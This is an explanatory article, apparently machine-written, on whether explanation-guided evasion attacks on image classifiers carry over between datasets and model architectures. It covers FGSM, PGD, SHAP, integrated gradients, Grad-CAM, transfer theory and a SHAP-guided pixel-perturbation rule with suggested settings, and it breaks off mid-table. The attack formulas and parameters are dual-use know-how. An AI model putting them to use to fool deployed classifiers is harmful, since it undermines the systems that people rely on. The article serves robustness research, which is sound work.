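# Do explanation-guided evasion attacks carry over between image datasets and model architectures?

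## Explanation-guided attacks and the two ways an attack can carry over

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "seven" to a picture. In an evasion attack, someone slightly alters a picture so that a trained classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. The attack leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Researchers built feature-attribution methods to make neural networks easier to understand and audit. For an image classifier, these methods score each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. In an explanation-guided evasion attack, the attacker first computes these scores and then uses them to choose which pixels to change or how far to change them.

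An explanation-guided attack that works well on one classifier can carry over to another in two ways. The attacker may be able to repeat the whole procedure on the new classifier, or the images already made may fool the new classifier too. Evidence for one kind of carry-over can give almost no support for the other.

### Evasion attacks and their budgets

*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) starts with a classifier f and an image x that f labels correctly, so f(x) = y, where y is the true label. A perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixel values, succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y and its size ‖δ‖ stays below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

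The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under all three norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows the small shift but not the single white pixel, and an L0 budget of 10 does the opposite. Explanation-guided attacks tend to concentrate their changes on a few pixels, so the choice of norm can determine whether they do better or worse than an attack that spreads small changes over many pixels.

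The attack that most of this literature uses as its point of comparison is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed. It spends an L-infinity budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights and J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient up or down by exactly ε. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*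 (2016) that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

One long step relies on a gradient that holds only near the starting picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made their main attack, takes many short steps of length α and recomputes the gradient at each:

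$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Π is the projection back into the budget, which for an L-infinity budget means clipping each pixel. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, three upward steps take it to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62, and the projection cuts the last value back to 0.60. PGD usually begins from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may restart it many times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack, so beating one-step FGSM is a rather weak test of an explanation-guided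 attack.

### Scoring pixels: SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. If F is the set of all features and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, feature i receives

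$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference feature i makes when it joins the group S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the sum is an average over orderings.

For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and an absent feature counts as 0. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. If x₁ is added second, the output rises from 0 to 1. The score for x₁ is the average of these two changes, 1/2, and x₂ also gets 1/2 by the same reasoning. The two scores add up to the output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only this one satisfies local accuracy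 and two other conditions, one on missing features and one on consistency between models.

Real models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP replaces the absent ones with their expected values. An exact computation would also have to go through every subset of features, and an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that this computation is NP-hard, and in practice everyone approximates it. Kernel SHAP runs the model on many partly blanked copies of the input and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, so it needs access only to those outputs. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a network, so it needs access to the network's internals. Saying that an attack "uses SHAP" therefore doesn't specify how much access to the model the attacker needs.

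Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input x with a baseline x′, for images usually an all-black picture, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method needs access to the model's gradients and computes them between 20 and 300 times per picture. It disagrees with SHAP on the example above. The first input is always the smaller along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so x₁ receives the entire score of 1 and x₂ receives 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Their method has its own uniqueness theorems,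 but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each theorem fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. So there is no single correct map of important pixels, and a result obtained with one attribution method may not hold with another.

Attributions also don't measure exactly what an attacker needs to know. An attribution compares the image with a baseline that may be far away, while the attacker can move only within ε of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises with x until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the input deserves full credit for the output, but an attacker who can change it by at most 0.5 can't affect the output. With SHAP, the reverse can happen, and a pixel worth changing can score zero. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the score wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]),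 the weight times the difference from the average value. A pixel at its average value therefore scores zero however large its weight, although FGSM would change it by ε and gain from doing so. Whether attributions help an attack has to be tested by experiment, because it doesn't follow from their definitions.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, scores regions where the other two score pixels. A convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small maps Aᵏ, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score yᶜ over the Z positions of each map to obtain a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

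$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the user stretches to the size of the picture. The grid can direct an attack to the dog's head but is too coarse to rank the pixels within it. The method needs gradients at a convolutional layer, so it requires some adaptation for networks without such layers.

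### Attacks guided by explanations and attacks on explanations

*A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, distinguishes explanation-guided attacks from attacks on explanations. An explanation-guided attack uses an explanation to change the label a model assigns. Examples are the SHAP attack in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) and EG-Booster, which adds explanations to existing attacks. An attack on explanations makes the explanation false while leaving the label the same. For example, a doctor might receive the right diagnosis with the wrong part of the scan highlighted.

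An attack that uses attributions is not necessarily an evasion attack. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) takes a picture from the class that the model ranks second, uses attributions to pick out its highest-scoring pixels, and blends them faintly into the original image. The aim is to distort the explanation while keeping the predicted class, so a high success rate for this attack is no evidence about evasion. Other attacks target the prediction while also controlling the explanation. Pachl and colleagues define guided attacks rather narrowly, as ones that change the prediction while the explanation still looks similar, which helps an attacker avoid notice. An attacker who cares only about the label does not need to keep the explanation similar.

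### Running the recipe again and reusing the pictures

Method reuse means running the same attack method again, with full access, on another dataset or model. Example transfer means that an adversarial image made against one model also fools another. The model used to make the image is the surrogate, and the one it is meant to fool is the target.

In a hypothetical example, three classifiers, A, B and C, are trained for the same task, and all three label the same 100 pictures correctly. A researcher runs the same attack method on each classifier in turn and tests each batch of altered pictures on all three.

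| Pictures made on | Fool A | Fool B | Fool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 15 | 91 | 11 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 97 |

The diagonal measures method reuse and averages 94 out of 100, while the other cells measure example transfer and average 11. A paper that printed only the diagonal could truthfully report that the attack works on three architectures, but readers could easily take this to mean that images made to fool one architecture also fool the others, which the diagonal doesn't measure. The method computes new gradients or attributions for each classifier, so it adapts to what that classifier has learned, whereas a finished image stays the same.

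Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether attacks carry over between networks trained on different data and between different kinds of model. They trained five neural networks on separate portions of MNIST and tuned FGSM until nearly every altered digit fooled the network it was made against. At least 49% of the digits also fooled each of the other networks. The rates varied widely between different kinds of model. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, mislabelled 91.43% of the digits made against a logistic regression model, while the neural network in the same experiment mislabelled at most 38.27% of the digits made against any one model.

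Transferred attacks sometimes succeed more often than attacks made with full access to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that they had trained on adversarial pictures as a defence. The ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial digits made against it and 40.9% of those made against the defended network, which is the expected order. The defended network mislabelled 17.9% of the digits made against it and 19.6% of those made against the ordinary one. The difference is small, but it means the full-access attack missed some adversarial inputs, since an attacker with full access to the defended network could also have submitted the transferred digits. One possible cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead gradient-based attacks even though the model is no safer.

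Across datasets, example transfer needs a further condition. Papernot and colleagues speak of models trained to perform the same task, and with reason: a cat altered to pass for a dog has no right or wrong answer on a classifier of digits. A recipe can move from cats to digits without difficulty. A finished picture can move only between classifiers that share a set of labels, even if they learned it from different photographs. (Neither sense has much to do with "transfer learning", the reuse of a trained network's knowledge for a new task.)

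### Access, capacity and backbones

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, Mądry and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the rough architecture and the training data but does not have the model itself. FGSM, PGD, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all require white-box access to the model they are run on. In example transfer that model is the surrogate, so an attacker can use these methods against a black-box target.

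The literature often calls Kernel SHAP and similar explainers "model-agnostic", meaning that they run on any model whose outputs the user can observe. This property supports method reuse, although each new model requires many new queries. It gives no reason to expect that the scores computed for one model, or a picture built from them, will suit another.

A model's capacity is the complexity of the functions it can fit. Researchers usually estimate it by the number of parameters, the depth (number of layers) or the width (units per layer). Goodfellow and colleagues raised capacity in this sense when they widened their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. These measures are crude, because two networks with the same number of parameters may differ in architecture and in what they can learn. A study that replaces a small network of one design with a large network of another changes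 both capacity and architecture.

Many classifiers consist of a backbone, which is a network already trained to extract features on a large image collection such as ImageNet, and a head, which is one or a few new layers that turn those features into labels for the new task. Head-only tuning trains the head and leaves the backbone frozen, while full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Two classifiers with the same frozen backbone compute identical features up to the head, so an attacker who can download that backbone has most of the target model, even without seeing its head. After full fine-tuning, the public backbone only approximates the target's backbone.

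### Evasion rate and transfer rate

The evasion rate is the share of test pictures that the classifier mislabels after the attack. The transfer rate is the share that a target classifier mislabels when the attacker made the pictures using a surrogate. Both rates depend on which pictures are counted.

Classifiers make mistakes without any attack, and counting these as successes inflates the evasion rate. Selvaraju and colleagues list an error of 30.38% for VGG-16 on ImageNet when only its top guess counts, so an attack that changed nothing would score an evasion rate of 30.38% over all the test pictures. Suppose that VGG-16 already mislabels 304 of 1,000 pictures and that these stay wrong. An attack that fools it on 95% of the other 696 scores 96.5% over the whole set, while one that fools it on 10% of them scores 37.4%. The inflation is much larger for the weak attack, so it usually affects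 transferred pictures most, because they tend to do worse than pictures made with full access to the classifier. If method reuse had a true rate of 95% and example transfer 10%, the gap between them would shrink from 85 points to 59. Counting only the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack avoids this problem, and for a transfer rate that classifier has to be the target.

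Other choices of denominator also change the transfer rate. If 40 of 100 altered pictures fool the surrogate and 20 of those 40 fool the target, the rate is 20% of all the pictures or 50% of the successful ones, and the 50% figure doesn't show how rarely the attack fooled the surrogate. Even a careful paper can contain two definitions. Papernot and colleagues introduce transferability with a formula that counts every picture on which the target's prediction changes, which would include pictures whose wrong label the perturbation happens to correct, but the rates they report count misclassified pictures.

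### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can identify conditions under which a perturbation that fools one model should fool another, but not how often real networks meet them. Studies that run an attack afresh on each model can establish method reuse but not example transfer, however many datasets they use. They can also isolate what the explanations added if they run the same attack without attributions at the same budget. Experiments on unseen models measure example transfer directly, but only for the pairs of models they include. Explaining why a transfer rate rises or falls requires experiments that vary model size, architecture or the tuning of a shared backbone while holding the rest fixed. Benchmarks test many attacks with the same budget and the same way of counting, which makes their rates comparable. Tests on commercial recognition services show whether examples transfer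 to a system that the attacker did not choose or train, but the operators seldom disclose what they run, so the results are hard to explain.

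## What theory predicts

### Attribution and sensitivity in a linear score

In a linear classifier, it is easy to compare a pixel's attribution with the damage an attacker can do by changing it. Suppose a picture has three pixels, and the score for its correct label is s(x) = w·x, the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. The weight wᵢ is the rate at which the score rises as pixel i gets brighter. Measured against a baseline b, the attribution of pixel i is

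$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

When b is each pixel's average value, this is the score that Lundberg and Lee derived for SHAP. It holds for any baseline, because pixel i changes the model's output by the same amount whichever other pixels are already known. Integrated gradients gives the same score, because the gradient equals w everywhere on the path from the baseline.

Take w = (2, 1, −1), a baseline of 0.5 for every pixel and the picture x = (0.5, 0.9, 0.1).

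| Pixel | Weight | Value | Attribution, grey baseline (0.5) | Attribution, black baseline (0) | Largest fall in score from a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

An attacker may change two pixels by 0.1 each. Choosing the two with the highest attributions on the grey baseline lowers the score by 0.2, but changing pixel 1 and either of the others would lower it by 0.3. The attacker misses pixel 1, to which the score is most sensitive, because its value equals the baseline. With a black baseline, pixel 1 has the highest attribution, although the picture and the classifier are unchanged.

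So the attributions depend on the baseline, but the damage from a small change depends only on the weights. Ranking pixels by attribution and by damage gives the same order if the attack resets pixels to the baseline, because each reset lowers the score by exactly the pixel's attribution. The rankings also match, ignoring sign, when all pixels are equally far from the baseline, as in a picture with only black and white pixels and a grey baseline.

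This is a reason to expect differences between datasets. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are close to black or white, so they are about equally far from a grey baseline, and the attributions would rank them roughly by weight. Photographs contain many intermediate tones, so the ranking depends much more on the distance from the baseline. (With SHAP's usual baseline of average values, the ranking does not follow weight even on digits, because a border pixel that is black in every picture scores zero.) If attributions help an attack on digits, that is therefore weak evidence that they will help on photographs.

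The sign of an attribution gives the direction in which to move the pixel. To lower the score, an attack has to darken pixels with positive weights and brighten pixels with negative weights. A positive attribution means that the weight and the difference xᵢ − bᵢ have the same sign, so moving the pixel towards the baseline lowers the score. With the grey baseline, the attack has to darken pixel 2 from 0.9 and brighten pixel 3 from 0.1. If the attribution is negative, the pixel has to move away from the baseline. Pixel 3 has an attribution of −0.1 with the black baseline, and it still needs brightening. An attack that blacked out every pixel with a large attribution of either sign would therefore lose some of its effect, since blacking out pixel 3 raises the score by 0.1. An attribution of zero gives no direction. In a neural network the gradient takes the place of w and varies from point to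 point, so even the sign rule can fail at the original picture.

### How much of an attack reaches another model

The same linear reasoning also gives an estimate of example transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define the transferability of an adversarial image as the loss that the target model incurs on it. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the original picture and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. To first order, that is, ignoring any curvature, a perturbation δ changes the target's loss by δ·g. The attacker sees only the surrogate and has an L2 budget of ε, so the best available step is the one of length ε along ĝ. Substituting that step gives

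$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\,\cos(\hat g, g)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because its length cancels out. If the surrogate is the target, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂, the most any L2 attack can achieve at this level of approximation.

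Suppose the target is the three-pixel classifier above, the loss is minus its score, and the surrogate has weights (1, 2, −1). Both gradients have length √6, and the cosine between them is 5/6. With ε = 0.3, an attack with full access lowers the target's score from 1.80 to 1.07, and the transferred image lowers it to 1.19. If the classifier changes its label when the score falls below 1.10, the transferred image fails, even though it achieves 83% of the largest possible reduction. With ε = 0.4 it would succeed, at a score of 0.98. Because a transfer rate counts only label changes, it can change sharply with a small change in ε while the alignment between the models stays the same.

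Transfer also depends on the norm used to limit the changes. An L-infinity step, as in FGSM, uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. In this example, both models' gradients have the same signs at all three pixels, so the transferred image does as much damage as one made with full access to the target. Under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the changes, the best step puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest gradient. The surrogate's largest gradient is at pixel 2, but the target's weight there is half its weight on pixel 1, so the transferred image does half the possible damage. These figures depend on the weights chosen, but they show that a sparse attack can lose more effectiveness than a dense one when the most important pixel differs between the surrogate and the target. Explanation-guided attacks face this risk because they also tend to concentrate on a few pixels.

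The formula also implies that images made on model A may fool model B more often than images made on B fool A. The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but the formula also uses the length of the target model's gradient, which can differ between A and B.

### What an attribution mask would have to do

Demontis and colleagues do not consider masks. The extension that follows is not in their paper, though it uses only their algebra. Let M be the set of pixels that an attribution method selects on the surrogate, and let ĝ_M and g_M be the two gradients with every other entry set to zero. If the attacker spends the whole L2 budget inside the mask, the target's loss rises by about

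$$\Delta \ell_M \approx \varepsilon\,\|g_M\|_2\,\cos(\hat g_M, g_M)$$

Dropping pixels usually shortens the target's gradient and never lengthens it, so a mask helps only if the cosine rises by a larger factor than the gradient's length falls. For example, if the full gradient has length 1 and the unmasked cosine is 0.20, the unmasked attack scores 1 × 0.20 = 0.20. A cosine of 0.20 is low, but it is far above the value of about 0.04 that is typical of two random directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit. A mask that keeps 0.8 of the length and raises the cosine to 0.30 scores 0.24. A narrower mask that keeps only 0.5 of the length scores 0.15 at the same cosine, which is worse than no mask, and would need a cosine above 0.40 to improve on the unmasked attack.

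The prediction is less favourable for method reuse. An attacker with full access computes the target's own gradient, so the cosine is 1 with or without a mask, and restricting the step cannot increase the damage. If a masked attack beats a gradient attack with full access at the same L2 budget, first-order theory cannot explain the result. The cause may be curvature, or the researchers may have run the gradient attack with too few steps.

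Masks are harder to justify under an L-infinity budget, even for transfer. Each pixel may change by at most ε, so leaving some pixels unchanged doesn't let the attacker change others more. A mask helps only if the changes it leaves out would together have lowered the target model's loss.

A high attribution on the surrogate does not guarantee that the target is sensitive to the same pixel. With the grey baseline, the surrogate (1, 2, −1) assigns the three pixels attributions of 0, 0.8 and 0.4, so a two-pixel mask leaves out pixel 1. Inside the mask, the cosine between the two models' gradients rises from 0.83 to 0.95, but the norm of the target's gradient falls from 2.45 to 1.41, and the product of the two falls from 2.04 to 1.34. A mask helps transfer only if the attributions pick out pixels that both models use in the same way, which the definition of an attribution does not ensure.

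### Complex targets and simple surrogates

Demontis and colleagues predict that transfer attacks work best with a simple surrogate and a complex target. A complex, weakly regularised target tends to have large input gradients, so any given perturbation should harm it more, whichever surrogate the attacker used. (Regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps the learned function simple.) A complex surrogate should do worse because its loss depends heavily on the particular pictures in its training set, so the attacker may end up at a peak in the loss that is specific to that model. Demontis and colleagues measure this dependence by the variance of the surrogate's loss on a given picture when they retrain it on different samples of the same data. Their experiments with evasion attacks mostly agree with these predictions.

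They use "complexity" to mean capacity, and they stress that it can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm, such as weakly and strongly regularised versions of one network. The prediction therefore doesn't establish whether a vision transformer should be a better surrogate than a convolutional network with the same number of parameters. The cosine can be compared across different kinds of model, but computing it requires the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker lacks.

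Later work qualifies the advice about simple surrogates. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, analyse attacks that use several surrogates at once. They recommend using more surrogates and more diverse ones, but reducing their complexity only when they overfit. A surrogate can also be too smooth. According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), adversarially training the surrogate with a small budget raises success rates, but they start to fall when the budget is large. This fits the formula, in which a stable gradient doesn't help if it points away from the target's gradient. Robustness alone seems to be a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by their accuracy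 under a strong white-box attack. The ranking's correlations with transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with no consistent direction.

### Where the first-order argument fails

Demontis and colleagues note that the linear approximation holds for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the function is close to linear. Turning a few black pixels white is far from a small perturbation, so the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts the loss at the altered one.

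The gradient can be a poor guide even close to the original image. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) finds that the gradients of ordinary networks are noisy at small scales. Across 5,000 images, averaging the surrogate's gradient over nearby points made it more similar, on average, to the target's gradient. So a low cosine similarity between two models' gradients at a single point may understate how much the models have in common, and an attack that smooths its gradients can do better than the formula predicts.

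In attacks with many steps, the surrogate's and the target's gradients may also become increasingly different after the first few iterations. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found this by comparing the gradients along the path of the attack. Its experiments used pairs of VGG-19 networks, so the gradients can diverge even when the architectures are the same. The cosine similarity between the gradients on the unaltered image is therefore a better predictor of transfer for FGSM than for a long run of PGD.

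### Interactions between perturbed pixels

A linear score adds up the effects of separate changes, but in a neural network two changes together can do more than the sum of what each does alone. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, base an account of transfer on this difference. They use Shapley values, but the players are the changes to the pixels, and the payout is how far the strongest wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's. For two changes i and j, the interaction is

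$$I_{ij} = \phi(\{i,j\}) - \big[\phi(i \text{ without } j) + \phi(j \text{ without } i)\big]$$

where the first term treats the two changes as one player. If each of two changes gains 1 point alone and they gain 5 together, their interaction is 3. These values describe the attack, whereas the SHAP values in an explanation-guided attack describe the classifier's response to the picture, so a result about one doesn't carry over to the other.

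Wang and colleagues show that the interaction is approximately δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score or loss. For a linear score, H is zero and there are no interactions. They also derive that an attack with many steps produces larger interactions on average than a single step of similar size. Earlier work had found that attacks with many steps overfit the surrogate and transfer less well, so Wang and colleagues infer that interactions and transferability are negatively correlated. The derivation drops higher-order terms and leaves out the sign and clipping operations that practical L-infinity attacks use.

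As a test, they generated perturbations of equal L2 size on ResNets and DenseNets, two families of convolutional network, and transferred them from one family to the other. Perturbations with smaller interactions did transfer better. They also built an attack that penalises interactions directly. For images made on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception-v4, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, its success rate was 63.0%, compared with 37.6% for PGD. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because they changed the interactions deliberately. But the penalty may have other effects, such as stopping the attack from relying on a few tightly coordinated pixels.

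Their tables also allow a rougher check, comparing two older attacks that both transfer better than PGD. One averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes more of its gradient from the shortcut connections between layers. The attack with the smaller average interaction had the higher success rate in 18 of 26 surrogate-target pairs, but in only 2 of the 6 pairs with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Average interaction separates PGD from the better attacks more reliably than it ranks the better attacks against each other.

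Two years later, several members of the group returned to the theory in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write there that the earlier version had not proved the negative correlation. They call analysing transferability mathematically an "ill-defined problem", because transferability depends on how the two models differ, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. Their proof therefore assumes that networks share some visual concepts for each class but usually differ in their runner-up label. If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, the attack pushes the picture towards "dog", and much of that push is wasted on a target that ranks "horse" second. A surrogate that spreads its remaining confidence over several similar labels leads to a more general attack and, they show, to smaller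 interactions. They claim to cover twelve existing methods, including one that uses the importance of a network's internal features. The proofs rely on a second-order approximation and on the assumption that the perturbation barely changes which units of the network are active.

An outside group obtained a more mixed result. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, split adversarial images into those with high and low interactions and compared how well each half transferred. For high-order interactions, in which two parts of the picture act together while most of the rest is visible, images with higher values transferred better when they were generated on ResNet-18 but worse when they were generated on Swin-T, a vision transformer. This does not directly refute Wang and colleagues, because the players are patches of the image rather than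 changes to it, the payout is confidence in the correct label, and the study used only fifty images. But the reversal raises the possibility that the relation between interactions and transfer depends on the surrogate's architecture, and Wang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

The account's implications for attribution masks are also unclear. If a mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, and the changes are equal and have the same total L2 size as before, each remaining change doubles. The interaction within each remaining pair then quadruples, but only about a sixteenth of the pairs are left, so the total would fall if all pairs were alike. It may not fall in practice, because Wang and colleagues report much stronger interactions between neighbouring parts of a perturbation, and a mask that covers one object keeps many neighbours together.

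### Bounds on transfer

Other theorists try to guarantee a minimum amount of transfer instead of estimating it. For targeted attacks, *TRS* (2021) derives a bound of the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

where S is the similarity of the two models' loss gradients. The constants C and k depend, among other things, on how smooth the models are, and for less smooth models C falls and k rises, which weakens the guarantee. The bound is also insensitive when the gradients are poorly aligned. Raising S from 0.20 to 0.30, as in the example of the good mask, reduces the square root only from 0.89 to 0.84.

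Work from 2025 and 2026 shifts the emphasis from gradients at one point to differences between whole models. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) relates transfer to how flat the surrogate's loss is around the finished adversarial image and to the largest gap between the surrogate's and target's losses near that image. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes a similar result for attacks with several surrogates, where transfer depends on the attack's error on the surrogates and the largest discrepancy among them, both of which an attacker can compute.

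*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), on generating adversarial images that carry a chosen wrong label, gives a lower bound on the share of a population of target models that are fooled. The bound is 1 − 2κ/γ², where κ is an upper limit on the models' average discrepancy and γ is the ideal margin in favour of the attacker's label. With κ = 0.02 and γ = 0.4, at least 75% of the models are fooled. If γ is halved to 0.2, the guaranteed share drops to zero, although the real share may be much higher. The limit κ is an assumption that an attacker can't check without access to the targets. None of these bounds contains a term for attribution, so explanation guidance would improve them only if the attributions improved a quantity they do contain, such as flatness or the margin.

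## The same SHAP attack run on four image datasets

Mollard and colleagues ran the same SHAP-guided attack on four pairs of dataset and network, with networks ranging from about 76,000 to more than 66 million parameters. After the attack, every network mislabelled at least 60% of the pictures, so the method does carry over to new images and models. It is much harder to tell why its success varied, because the images and the network nearly always changed together. They posted the paper in January 2026 with a note naming a September 2024 symposium, so the experiments are probably older than the posting date suggests.

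### The butterfly pattern

The attack relies on a regularity in SHAP values. Mollard and colleagues treat each colour channel of each pixel as a separate feature, so a 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 features. They plotted the SHAP values of single features against their brightness across 100 pictures from Animal Faces, a set of animal portraits. Some plots rise, some fall and some bend, but all cross or approach zero at about the same brightness. When they overlaid the plots for every feature in 500 pictures, the points formed a butterfly shape, wide at the dark and bright ends and narrow in between. The narrow part lies at a brightness of about 0.4 for Animal Faces and 0.3 or below for MNIST.

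Mollard and colleagues conclude that mid-range features have little influence on a well-fitted classifier, while very dark and very bright ones can have a lot. They used different datasets and architectures to rule out that the pattern was specific to one of them, and found it in all four datasets.

The pattern may come from the definition of SHAP rather than from anything the four networks learned. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value plotted against its brightness is a straight line that crosses zero at the feature's average. If most features have similar averages, the rising and falling lines fan out from one point and form a butterfly. MNIST digits are mostly black, so their averages are low, which fits the lower position of the butterfly's narrow part. Any network that responds roughly linearly to single pixels should produce a butterfly, so finding one on a fifth dataset would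 be little reason to expect the attack to succeed there.

### The rule for changing pixels

The attack leaves mid-range features alone and changes dark and bright ones that have large SHAP values. With x for a feature's brightness and φ for its SHAP value, the printed formula amounts to

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \begin{cases} -|\phi| & \text{if } x \ge 1-h \text{ and } |\phi| \ge v \\ +|\phi| & \text{if } x \le h \text{ and } |\phi| \ge v \end{cases}$$

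Here v is the smallest absolute SHAP value that counts as large, h is how far from black or white a feature may be, and ε is the attack's strength. Mollard and colleagues suggest starting with v = 2σ, h between 0.2 and 0.3, and ε = 1/(20σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the SHAP values.

These settings imply a minimum change. A feature exactly at the threshold moves by

$$\varepsilon v = \frac{1}{20\sigma} \times 2\sigma = 0.1$$

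or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A feature with a SHAP value of 4σ moves by 0.2, and one with 10σ moves by 0.5. The formula sets no upper limit, and Mollard and colleagues mention no clipping. The changes are also sparse. Thousands of SHAP values add up to a single difference in the model's output, so their mean is close to zero, and by Chebyshev's inequality at most about a quarter of them can lie 2σ or more away from it.

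The formula doesn't match the description around it. Mollard and colleagues write that features with positive SHAP values should move towards the neutral region and features with negative values towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer. They reason that because pixels are correlated, the network could still recognise the pattern from the gap left by erasing only the evidence for the correct label, so the attack should also strengthen the evidence against that label. But the formula uses the absolute value of φ, which sends every selected feature towards the neutral region. Removing the absolute-value bars would make the formula match the description, so the bars are probably a misprint. For a picture with σ = 0.001 and h = 0.25, the suggested settings give v = 0.002 and ε = 50, and the two versions of the formula give the following results.

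| Brightness | SHAP value | New brightness, printed formula | New brightness, rule in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.003 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
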